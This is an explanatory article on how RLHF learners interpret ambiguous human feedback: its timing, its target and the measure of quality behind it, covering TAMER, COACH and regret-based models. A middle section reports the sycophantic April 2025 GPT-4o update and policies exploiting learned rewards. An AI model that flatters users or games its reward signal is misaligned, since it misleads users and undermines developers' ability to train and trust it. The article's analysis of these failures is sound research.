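# Learning from human feedback when it is uncertain what the human meant to evaluate

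## What human feedback is taken to mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that scores behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. For many goals, such as giving helpful answers or making a household robot considerate, nobody can write the formula because the goal is hard to define. RLHF replaces the formula with an estimate of what people value, which the system infers from their feedback. People give this feedback by picking the better of two answers, clicking thumbs up or down, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Chatbot developers use RLHF widely, and researchers have also applied it to robots, games and image generators.

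Every such signal is about something, but the signal seldom shows what. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a certain pill with food, gets the correct one-word reply "Yes", and clicks thumbs-down. The click might have any of these explanations:

- The reply was too short, or too cold.
- The click came late and was about an earlier answer in the same conversation.
- The chatbot gave a fuller reply yesterday, and the person was marking the decline.
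- The person wrongly believes that the pill belongs on an empty stomach.
- The person expects every medical answer to name a source.

The *evaluation target* of feedback is what the person meant to judge. It may be an action, a quantity (such as improvement since last time), an outcome the person believes has happened, or a criterion.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the common interpretation that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is probably true, but it doesn't identify what the user was judging. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how a click may not be a judgment of the reply it is attached to. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favour wordy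 replies over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks or good night. Written comments are easier to interpret because, unlike a click alone, they have content that an evaluator can sort. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI evaluator separates comments that report an objective error from comments on taste, such as a complaint about tone, and human annotators check its work.

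### Rewards, returns and policies

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the person values it. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole course of behaviour, and later rewards often count for less, as in the standard definitions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself, and designers commonly treat a whole reply as one action, so its reward equals its return.

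RLHF has two stages. The first fits a *learned reward*, an estimate of the person's reward function, to the feedback. The second trains a policy to earn a high return under the learned reward. For language models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that the second stage maximises as

average of r̂(x, y) − λ · KL(policy, starting policy)

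Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy produces, and r̂ is the learned reward. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The person's own reward function does not appear in this expression, so if the first stage learns r̂ from a wrong interpretation of the feedback, the second stage still optimises the policy for r̂.

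### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn anything from a signal, the designer needs a *feedback model*: the assumed probability of each possible signal, given the person's reward function and the evaluation target. Most feedback models rest on one rule. A person who chooses among a set of options C is *Boltzmann-rational* if the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

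where R is the return and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are exponentially more likely, and the parameter β sets how reliably the person picks them. With two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

If A is worth one unit more than B, the person picks A 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0. The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding the same constant to both does not change the probability. The designer fits the learned reward by searching for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

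Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the rule with an entropy argument. Of all the choice patterns in which a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best option, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that the rule models everyone as noisy but unbiased in the same way, whereas real feedback varies with the person, the setting and the moment. The objection is fair, and the entropy argument does not answer it, because that argument concerns the size of people's errors and not their direction. The rule also assumes that annotators have a preference to report, which some annotators lack.

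A comparison fits the Boltzmann rule easily because the options are on the screen. A thumbs-down or an off switch is harder to fit because a reward function doesn't score button presses. Jeon and colleagues' framework, *reward-rational choice*, handles such signals by assuming which options the person had and a *grounding*, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann rule then applies to those behaviours.

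| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot halts and stays put, or carries on as planned |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour consistent with the words, all equally likely |
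| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person expected it to do |

The last row covers the thumbs-down. Jeon and colleagues ground punishment in the expected behaviour because experiments had shown that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. Suppose the one-word "Yes" is worth 2 to the person and β is 1. The probability of a thumbs-down is 73% if the person expected a reply worth 3, and 27% if they expected one worth 1. The reply and the person's values are the same in both cases, and the expected reply isn't logged. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who gets an unseen set of options wrong can infer a worse reward.

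The framework remains in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *MAVRL* (2026) also combines several types of feedback, each with its own explicit probability formula, but so far only with simulated feedback. Before any feedback arrives, the designer decides what each signal refers to.

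### The evaluation target as an unknown

The alternative is to treat the target as one more thing the learner does not know. Write f for a piece of feedback, θ for the parameters that fix the person's reward function, and z for the evaluation target. The feedback model is then p(f | θ, z). The *prior over intent*, p(z), holds the probabilities that the learner gives to the possible targets before it sees the feedback. The learner observes f and never z, so the probability it can compare with the data is a sum over targets:

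p(f | θ) = Σ_z p(z) · p(f | θ, z)

This is the law of total probability, simplified by assuming that a person's values do not influence what they choose to judge. If their values do influence that choice, p(z | θ) replaces p(z).

The same click can support different conclusions depending on p(z), the prior over what the click was about, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions for the person with the pill, one favouring brief replies and the other full replies. If the click was about the length of this reply, someone who prefers brief replies would click thumbs-down with probability 0.1, and someone who prefers full replies with probability 0.8. If it was about something earlier in the conversation, either would click thumbs-down with probability 0.3. After a thumbs-down, a learner that is certain the click was about length raises its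 probability that the person prefers full replies from 50% to 89%. A learner that gives the two targets equal probability raises it to 73%, and one that is certain the click was about something earlier leaves it at 50%.

Ordinary practice is the first of these learners. It puts all of p(z) on a single target, the sum shrinks to one term, and z drops out of the notation. The assumption is then easy to miss, although no prior over intent could be stronger. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a neighbouring habit: reward learning typically assumes that a person's input covers everything that matters for the task, while people can attend to only some features at once. (A *feature* is a measurable property of behaviour that the reward may depend on, such as politeness or distance from a table.)

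Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed what happens when z varies and the learner leaves it out. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the learner's input, which includes who the annotator was as well as the evaluation target. One of their examples is an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If a developer pools the two parts, the learner has no record of which criterion was used for each comparison. They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, given unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, ranks each option by its *Borda count*, the average probability that it beats the other options across all the hidden contexts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) restates the result with the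 annotator's type, the rubric or the situation as the hidden variable. The learner therefore does not recover the reward for the target it assumed or, in general, the average reward over targets. Its ranking depends on how often each target occurred in the data and on which alternatives each option was compared with.

A low β allows for clicks that disagree with the learned reward, but it treats them as random errors that average out with more data. If someone judges tone while the learner assumes they are judging accuracy, their clicks depart from the model in the same direction every time. More data then make the learner more confident in the wrong reward, even with a low β.

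### Three senses of trust

People may call a learned reward trustworthy because it predicts the next feedback from the person giving feedback, because it recovers that person's reward function, or because a policy that maximises it does what that person wants. Developers mostly measure prediction, usually by accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the human labels.

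A reward model can predict feedback well without capturing what people meant to evaluate. If every warm reply in the data is also long, a reward for length and a reward for warmth predict the same clicks, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Larian and colleagues showed that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, because some differences between reward functions never affect which behaviour is best there. The same problem arises when a model is mistaken about what the feedback refers to. If users click thumbs-up as they say goodbye, a model that scores goodbyes highly will predict their clicks well, whether or not they value goodbyes. There are proofs that good prediction can hide a wrong reward. Accuracy on familiar data therefore cannot show whether a reward model represents "the intended criterion or a convenient correlate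 of it", which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies as the central question about such a model.

A learned reward that predicts comparisons accurately can still produce poor behaviour when a policy is optimised for it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports an early controlled test on three simulated robot tasks, with about 52,000 comparisons for each. The learned rewards ordered between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly. Policies trained on them succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, almost all the training behaviour took place in front of the patient's face, where "move the spoon further this way" and "bring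 the spoon closer to the mouth" fit the comparisons equally well. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, because optimisation took it into situations that the feedback had never covered. Nobody had misread a person's intent, since the comparisons came from a program that applied the true reward.

Deployed chatbots have shown the same gap. Version 12 of the system in *CharacterFlywheel* won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic when scored by its learned reward, well above the usual 50–65%. But the depth of users' engagement, which is the developer's goal though perhaps not the user's, fell by 2.9%. OpenAI reports that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The new version did well in offline tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It then flattered people and endorsed their doubts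 and angry impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Recovery also does not guarantee a good result. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can learn very slowly from a reward that orders every pair of replies correctly, if that reward gives nearly equal scores to the replies the policy is likely to produce, because the training signal is then almost flat. In their experiments, a substitute reward that spread those scores further apart could produce a better policy than the true reward did. How well a learned reward works for training thus depends partly on the policy being trained. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models,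 supports this. Models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, but when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even top scorers often failed to help.

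## Which action the feedback was about

A learner may not know which action a person was judging. Someone training a robot or a game-playing agent takes a moment to press a button after seeing something good or bad. If the agent acts several times a second, it is rarely still performing the action that prompted the press. Researchers call matching feedback to actions *credit assignment*.

### Dividing a late signal among recent actions

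Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a widely used method as part of TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns only from a person pressing a positive or a negative key. It builds a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal the person would give for action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up predictions over later steps, because Knox and Stone treat each press as a full judgement of the action, including its long-run effects.

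To deal with late presses, they assume that each one is about a single past action and that the delay follows a known probability density f. The *credit* of an action is the probability that it was the target:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = time since the action ended to x = time since it began

The credits of all the recent actions add up to 1. Together they are a prior over which action the human meant to evaluate.

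Suppose feedback delays are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Each action lasts 0.3 seconds, and a press arrives just as one ends. An action's credit is the fraction of the 0.6-second range that it covers. The latest action covers 0.1 seconds of the range, so its credit is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. The action before it covers 0.3 seconds and receives 0.50, and the one before that covers 0.2 seconds and receives 0.33.

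| When the action took place | Credit if delays are 0.2–0.8 s | Credit if delays are 0.5–1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 s before the press | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.3–0.6 s before | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.6–0.9 s before | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.9–1.2 s before | 0 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that if the designer assumes delays 0.3 seconds longer, every share moves back one action. If the shorter delays are correct, the learner gives the most credit to the action before the most likely target, and it repeats this mistake at every press. For example, a robot that always drives forward and then turns left could learn to avoid driving forward because its trainer disliked the left turns.

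Knox and Stone expected the single-action assumption to fail at times, but thought the effects would probably be small because the credit still goes to several recent events. That is reasonable when a trainer judges a short run of actions. But if the action the trainer meant to judge falls outside the assumed range of delays, it gets no credit.

In Knox and Stone's Tetris tests, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could respond to each action before the next. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for this task, which divides the credit for each press among three or four actions. Over 20 attempts, the agents that 19 people trained collected more reward on average than two tuned versions of a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Approximate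 credit was good enough for that task, although the experiment did not compare different assumptions about the delay.

The result also depends on how the learner uses the credits. TAMER's prediction for a press is the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for recent actions. If the credits are the true probabilities, this sum is the average signal to expect. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that reads screen images, and they also changed the calculation. Their learner compares the full signal h with its prediction for each action separately, and minimises

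w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the action's credit. They describe the weights as a "prior belief about what the trainer intended to evaluate", and they expected this version to reflect more faithfully the idea that a signal is about an individual action.

The drawback of this change is that the learner also trains each action's prediction on signals that the person meant for its neighbours. Suppose a good action, worth +1, always comes just before a bad one, worth −1. Half the presses are timed so that the good action gets a credit of 0.7 and the bad one 0.3, the other half are timed so that the credits are reversed, and these credits are exactly right. With enough presses, TAMER's sum recovers the values +1 and −1, while the *Deep TAMER* calculation gives +0.16 and −0.16. The agent can still choose the better action because the order is correct, but noise can more easily hide such a small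 difference.

### When the assumed delay is wrong

Warnell and colleagues also compared two delay densities with human trainers on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions and rolls a ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Nine people trained agents that used a uniform density reaching back 4 seconds. Eight others trained agents that used a density from the original TAMER work, with an average delay of about half a second. The agents with the uniform density scored higher. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform density assigns more than half of the credit to that interval, while the TAMER density assigns only about 1%.

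The groups were small, but the explanation fits what the trainers did. Their delay depended on when the game showed a result and had little to do with reflexes. The chatbot users in *CharacterFlywheel* who saved their thumbs-up for the concrete answer behaved similarly. A designer who estimates the delay from reaction-time experiments will miss this kind of waiting.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) replaced the person with a program so that they could study the delay under tighter control. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal five steps from its starting point in an 8-by-8 maze. The program gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its signals arrived 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

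They first tested what happens when the learner ignores the delay. The baseline was DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from the maze's own reward for reaching the goal. A second version also added each human-style signal to the reward at the step when the signal arrived. Without a delay, this version did better than plain DQN. With the delay, 70% of the signals were credited to the wrong move, and the second version did only about as well as plain DQN. The results are averages over 30 runs.

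Arakawa and colleagues proposed DQN-TAMER, which keeps a separate model of the feedback and spreads each signal over recent moves. They gave each of the three possible delays equal probability, because a designer would not know the true probabilities. This misplaced about 27% of the credit, but DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods in the maze and in a harder taxi game.

This is limited evidence that the agent tolerates wrong assumptions about delay. The assumed probabilities covered the same three steps as the true ones, and their average delay was 1 step instead of 0.8. The agent could also learn from the game's reward, and it relied less on the feedback model as training went on. No experiment used the true probabilities, so the results cannot show how much the error hurt performance. Assuming delays of 3 to 5 steps would have been a harder test.

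A physical robot adds its own delay. In 2013 Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to teach a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi five behaviours, such as keeping a conversational distance. They assumed human delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, as in the example above. But Nexi took time to accelerate, so trainers saw a new action begin some time after the software had chosen it. Even if a trainer responded promptly to what they saw, the software could therefore assign their feedback to the wrong action.

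To address this, they lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and all other actions to 1.5 seconds. With longer actions, credit also has to be divided between actions less often. If presses fall at random moments during a series of 1.5-second actions, the assumed range of delays lies entirely within one action 60% of the time. This rises to 76% for 2.5-second actions and falls to zero for 0.3-second actions. However, longer actions make the robot slower, and it must continue a bad action until its time is up. One of the researchers did all the training, so the study does not show how well the settings suit other people.

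### Feedback on actions that have not happened yet

Every density described so far gives zero probability to actions that the agent has not yet taken. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this assumption by asking 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down and use objects. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described the messages as feedback, and Sophie's learning algorithm treated them all as rewards for what had already happened.

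Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight of them, fewer than half of their object messages were about the object Sophie had used last. The researchers also counted positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, sent while Sophie faced the shelf. They interpreted these messages as guidance because Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the objects. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent at least one. In interviews, many said they had used object messages to point out what Sophie should or should not use next, and some added that it "didn't seem to work".

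The interface may have encouraged this. Participants who learn that they can click to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about" could easily take clicking as a way to point. The counts are of people and of messages attached to objects, so they do not measure what share of all ordinary feedback is about future actions. They do show that simply telling people to give feedback did not limit them to evaluating past actions.

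Some messages may not have been about any particular action. On average, 70% of each person's messages were positive, and most participants sent more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie behaved well. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging the robot, though they also consider that people may have stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't react to them. A calculation in which the credit for each message must sum to 1 over past actions will treat encouragement as praise for whatever Sophie had just done.

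In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that people could guide its next action as well as reward it. In a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. Guidance gives the robot new information as well as a separate channel for messages about future actions, so the improvement does not show how much the misread rewards had hurt learning.

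People can judge a future action only if they can guess what it will be. *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, recommends that a learning agent show what it intends to do, for example by looking towards what it will use next. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) had the robot Nexi say the name of its next action, such as "left", while carrying out the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for judging what Nexi had done and another for what it had announced.

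Each pair of buttons had its own credit calculation, because people also take time to respond to an announcement. When a press was about an announced action, the learner stored the planned action with the state in which the robot expected to carry it out, and added this example to the same training data as the feedback on past actions. The researchers compare this to an adult who sees a child walking towards a dangerous street and shouts before the child has done anything wrong. A learner with only the ordinary buttons would apply the warning to the child's harmless steps on the pavement. The extra buttons could let a robot learn to avoid a harmful action without ever taking it.

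The 2012 paper describes a prototype and reports no experiment comparing training with and without the extra buttons. The 2013 paper on Nexi still called the idea preliminary. The researchers also planned to replace the separate buttons with speech and use pitch and volume to tell whether a remark was about the past or the future. Speech would be more natural for the trainer, but the robot would again have to infer what the buttons had made explicit.

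### Timing in recent systems

Newer systems collect richer feedback but often use a simpler model of delay. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) replaced the buttons with a window over which the trainer hovers a mouse to give a continuous score. They assumed a delay that was constant across trainers and, based on preliminary trials on themselves, moved each score back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games (a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek). A constant shift puts all the prior probability of what the trainer meant to evaluate on a single moment, whereas TAMER's density spreads it over several.

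Fifty people with no training in the method each gave 10 minutes of feedback per game. Agents trained with *GUIDE* reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents that used the same algorithm without human feedback. They also did better in the maze games than a version of Deep TAMER, but this comparison is weak evidence about which delay model is better, because *GUIDE* also used the game's own reward and Deep TAMER does not. In addition, the Deep TAMER version considered only delays of 0.2 to 1 second in the maze games. If 1 second was the right delay, almost all of its credit went to behaviour that came after the behaviour the person was evaluating.

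One result suggests that a single delay does not suit everyone. The participants also took cognitive tests, and those with faster reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because these participants' feedback lined up better with the behaviour they were judging.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the recordings of the same 50 people. They were concerned that trainers change their standards. For example, a trainer may praise exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Ji and Chen therefore converted the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time. Each 5-second window holds 10 short clips, which gives 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The learner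 then fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons.

This method assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for 5 seconds. If a trainer becomes stricter over the session, both scores in a pair fall by about the same amount, so the comparison still holds. An error in the assumed feedback delay does not cancel out. The clips are about half a second apart, so an error of one second attaches each score to a clip two places away, and many of the comparisons between close neighbours may be reversed.

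Ji and Chen show that people gave very different scores to clips that looked nearly identical but came from different times in the session, and they take this as evidence of changing standards. Wrongly timed scores would produce the same result, because two similar clips can follow very different behaviour. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

They measured how well agents kept learning after the human feedback ended, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the maze games. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, the windowed comparisons beat *GUIDE*'s direct prediction of scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse than *GUIDE* in the treasure hunt. A version that combined all 50 people's reward models by vote did best in every game, and in both maze games it beat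 a reward that experts had designed. Removing either the windows or the ties made the agents worse. Voting can cancel the errors of individual trainers, but not an error in timing that most of them share. None of these results shows how often a score was attached to the right behaviour.

Robotics researchers have also moved from scores to interventions, in which a person takes over or corrects the robot. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats an intervention as evidence of a preference and uses the robot's current state to decide how strongly that preference should influence learning. In three tasks with a real robot arm, the method learned well and reduced how much intervention was needed. It also did better than imitating the corrections when they were coarse or imprecise, though these are errors in the content of a correction rather than its timing. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*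 (2026) directly addresses late interventions.

The delay may itself carry information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) builds on the idea that people step in when a robot's behaviour exceeds what they will tolerate, and aims to use the timing of a correction to infer the robot's intended goal earlier. A learner that subtracts a fixed delay from every signal cannot do this, because it cannot distinguish a person who was distracted from one who saw the error at once but did not mind it until it grew.

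## Which measure of quality the person judged

Even when it is clear which action a person judged, it may be unclear how they measured its quality. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of -1 for every step, and it steps towards its destination. The person might consider only the reward for that step, or compare the step with the best one available or with the robot's usual wandering. These measures can lead to different feedback, even though the person's reward function is the same.

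V\*(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Vπ(s) and Qπ(s, a) are the corresponding returns if the agent follows its current policy, π, instead of acting as well as possible. The table applies five candidate quantities to two clips of a robot that starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away.

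| Quantity | Formula | Two steps towards | Two steps away | Probability of preferring "towards" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | r(s, a) for one action | −1 per step | −1 per step | 0.50 |
| Partial return | sum of r over the clip | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Advantage over the current policy | sum of Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) | +2 | −6 | over 0.99 |
| Regret | sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
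| Change in expected return | partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start) | 0 | −4 | 0.98 |

The probabilities are for a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so someone who judges partial return is equally likely to choose either. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, which is −5 from this starting point. The robot that moved towards the goal needs three more steps, so it can still achieve −5 and its regret is 0. The robot that moved away needs seven more, so it can achieve at best −9 and its regret is 4. Someone who judges regret prefers the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 0.98.

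The advantage figures depend on how the robot usually behaves. Those in the table are for a robot that stands still on half its turns and otherwise heads for the goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of +1 for this robot, but 0 for one that already takes the shortest route.

Regret is the negative of the change in expected return here because nothing depends on luck. With a lottery ticket, the two can differ. If the ticket costs more than its average prize, buying it has positive regret even if it wins, but the win raises the buyer's expected return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

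### Judging against the agent's current behaviour

If people judge an action's advantage over the current policy, the correct feedback for that action changes as the agent learns. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether human feedback changes this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Each participant learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

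The first step of the third round was the same for everyone. People whose dog had been bad gave it an average rating of +9.8, while those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The "bad" group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence against feedback models that, like TAMER's, ignore the agent's current behaviour, but weaker evidence for the advantage formula itself. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but people who had already seen two detours rated the step well below zero. Regret would explain their low ratings, but not the positive ratings from people whose dog had been bad. Participants may have combined a fixed standard with credit for improvement.

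MacGlashan and colleagues used the advantage formula because it reproduces three useful training strategies. Trainers can give stronger signals for larger improvements, and they can praise an action less as the agent masters it. They can also praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the agent can do better. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy's parameters, θ, after each action by

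α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, α sets the size of the change, π(s, a) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Algorithms in this family normally train a second model, a critic, to estimate how much better an action turned out than expected. COACH uses the person's feedback instead. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if this feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

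One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three behaviours taught directly, but not the two built up from simpler ones.

A further test showed how praise can discourage an action in TAMER. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of how good it was to stay still, which left driving forward with the higher estimate. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

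The comparison favored COACH, because the trainer knew the algorithms and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports. TAMER also has no way to reward a long sequence of past actions at once, which contributed to one of its two failures. The praise example still shows the error of treating a comment on improvement as a score on a fixed scale.

### When the algorithm expects a different quantity

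*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines how four algorithms respond when the same signal has different meanings. *Reward feedback* is the immediate reward. *Policy feedback* is 1 if the action matches what the trainer wants in that state, and 0 otherwise. *Advantage feedback* is the action's advantage over the current policy. The algorithms include Q-learning, a standard method that treats each signal as a reward and estimates the long-run total, and E-COACH, the researchers' own variant of COACH.

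| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| COACH | Can settle on a poor policy | Can settle on a poor policy | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails | Works with enough exploration | Unsettled; struggled in a test |
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | No proof; worked in a test |

TAMER fails with reward feedback because it relies on the trainer to account for long-run effects, which immediate rewards leave out. COACH has a subtler problem, which is that it gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. If a reward on the next step counts for less than 60% of one now, going right is better, but COACH goes left.

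E-COACH credits each action with all the feedback that follows it, discounting later signals. If the feedback is reward, these signals add up to the return that followed the action. If the feedback is advantage, it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, so the later signals average zero and only the action's own advantage remains. The same calculation therefore improves the policy in both cases, and the learner does not need to know which quantity the trainer had in mind.

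For reward and advantage feedback, the guarantee is only that learning reaches a point where the policy stops improving, and that policy may not be the best one. The guarantee also assumes that the trainer uses one kind of feedback consistently, which the dog experiment gives reason to doubt.

The proof for policy feedback adds up signals over infinitely many steps, so it does not cover a task that stops at a goal. If each step's signal counts for 90% of the one before, an agent five steps from the goal would collect 4.1 points by going straight there, but 5.3 by stepping towards the goal and back forever. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that treated human feedback as reward fell into such loops. However, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well in Shah and colleagues' grid test.

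### Partial return or regret

It is also uncertain which measure of quality people use when they compare clips. Most reward-learning research has assumed that they compare partial returns. Knox and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2022 paper, using proofs and data from people.

The proofs concern whether a reward function is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data can recover it up to differences that do not matter for behaviour. Knox and colleagues proved that the reward function is identifiable if people judge regret. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that people rank highest contain exactly the optimal actions. Any reward function that reproduces all the choice probabilities must therefore have the same optimal policies as the person's own.

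They showed that comparisons based on partial return can lack the necessary information in three situations:

- **People make no errors.** Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were only 9. In both cases, someone comparing partial returns ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last.
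- **Tasks can end at different times.** Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length. If a cost of 1 per step becomes a gain of 1, every choice probability stays the same, but the best policy changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.
- **Each clip contains one action.** The comparisons then carry no information about how much the person discounts later rewards.

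Random errors help in the first situation, because how often people choose an option can reveal how much better it is. This works only if people's errors follow the assumed formula, and Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on that. The theorems show how much information each kind of judgment would carry, but not which kind people make.

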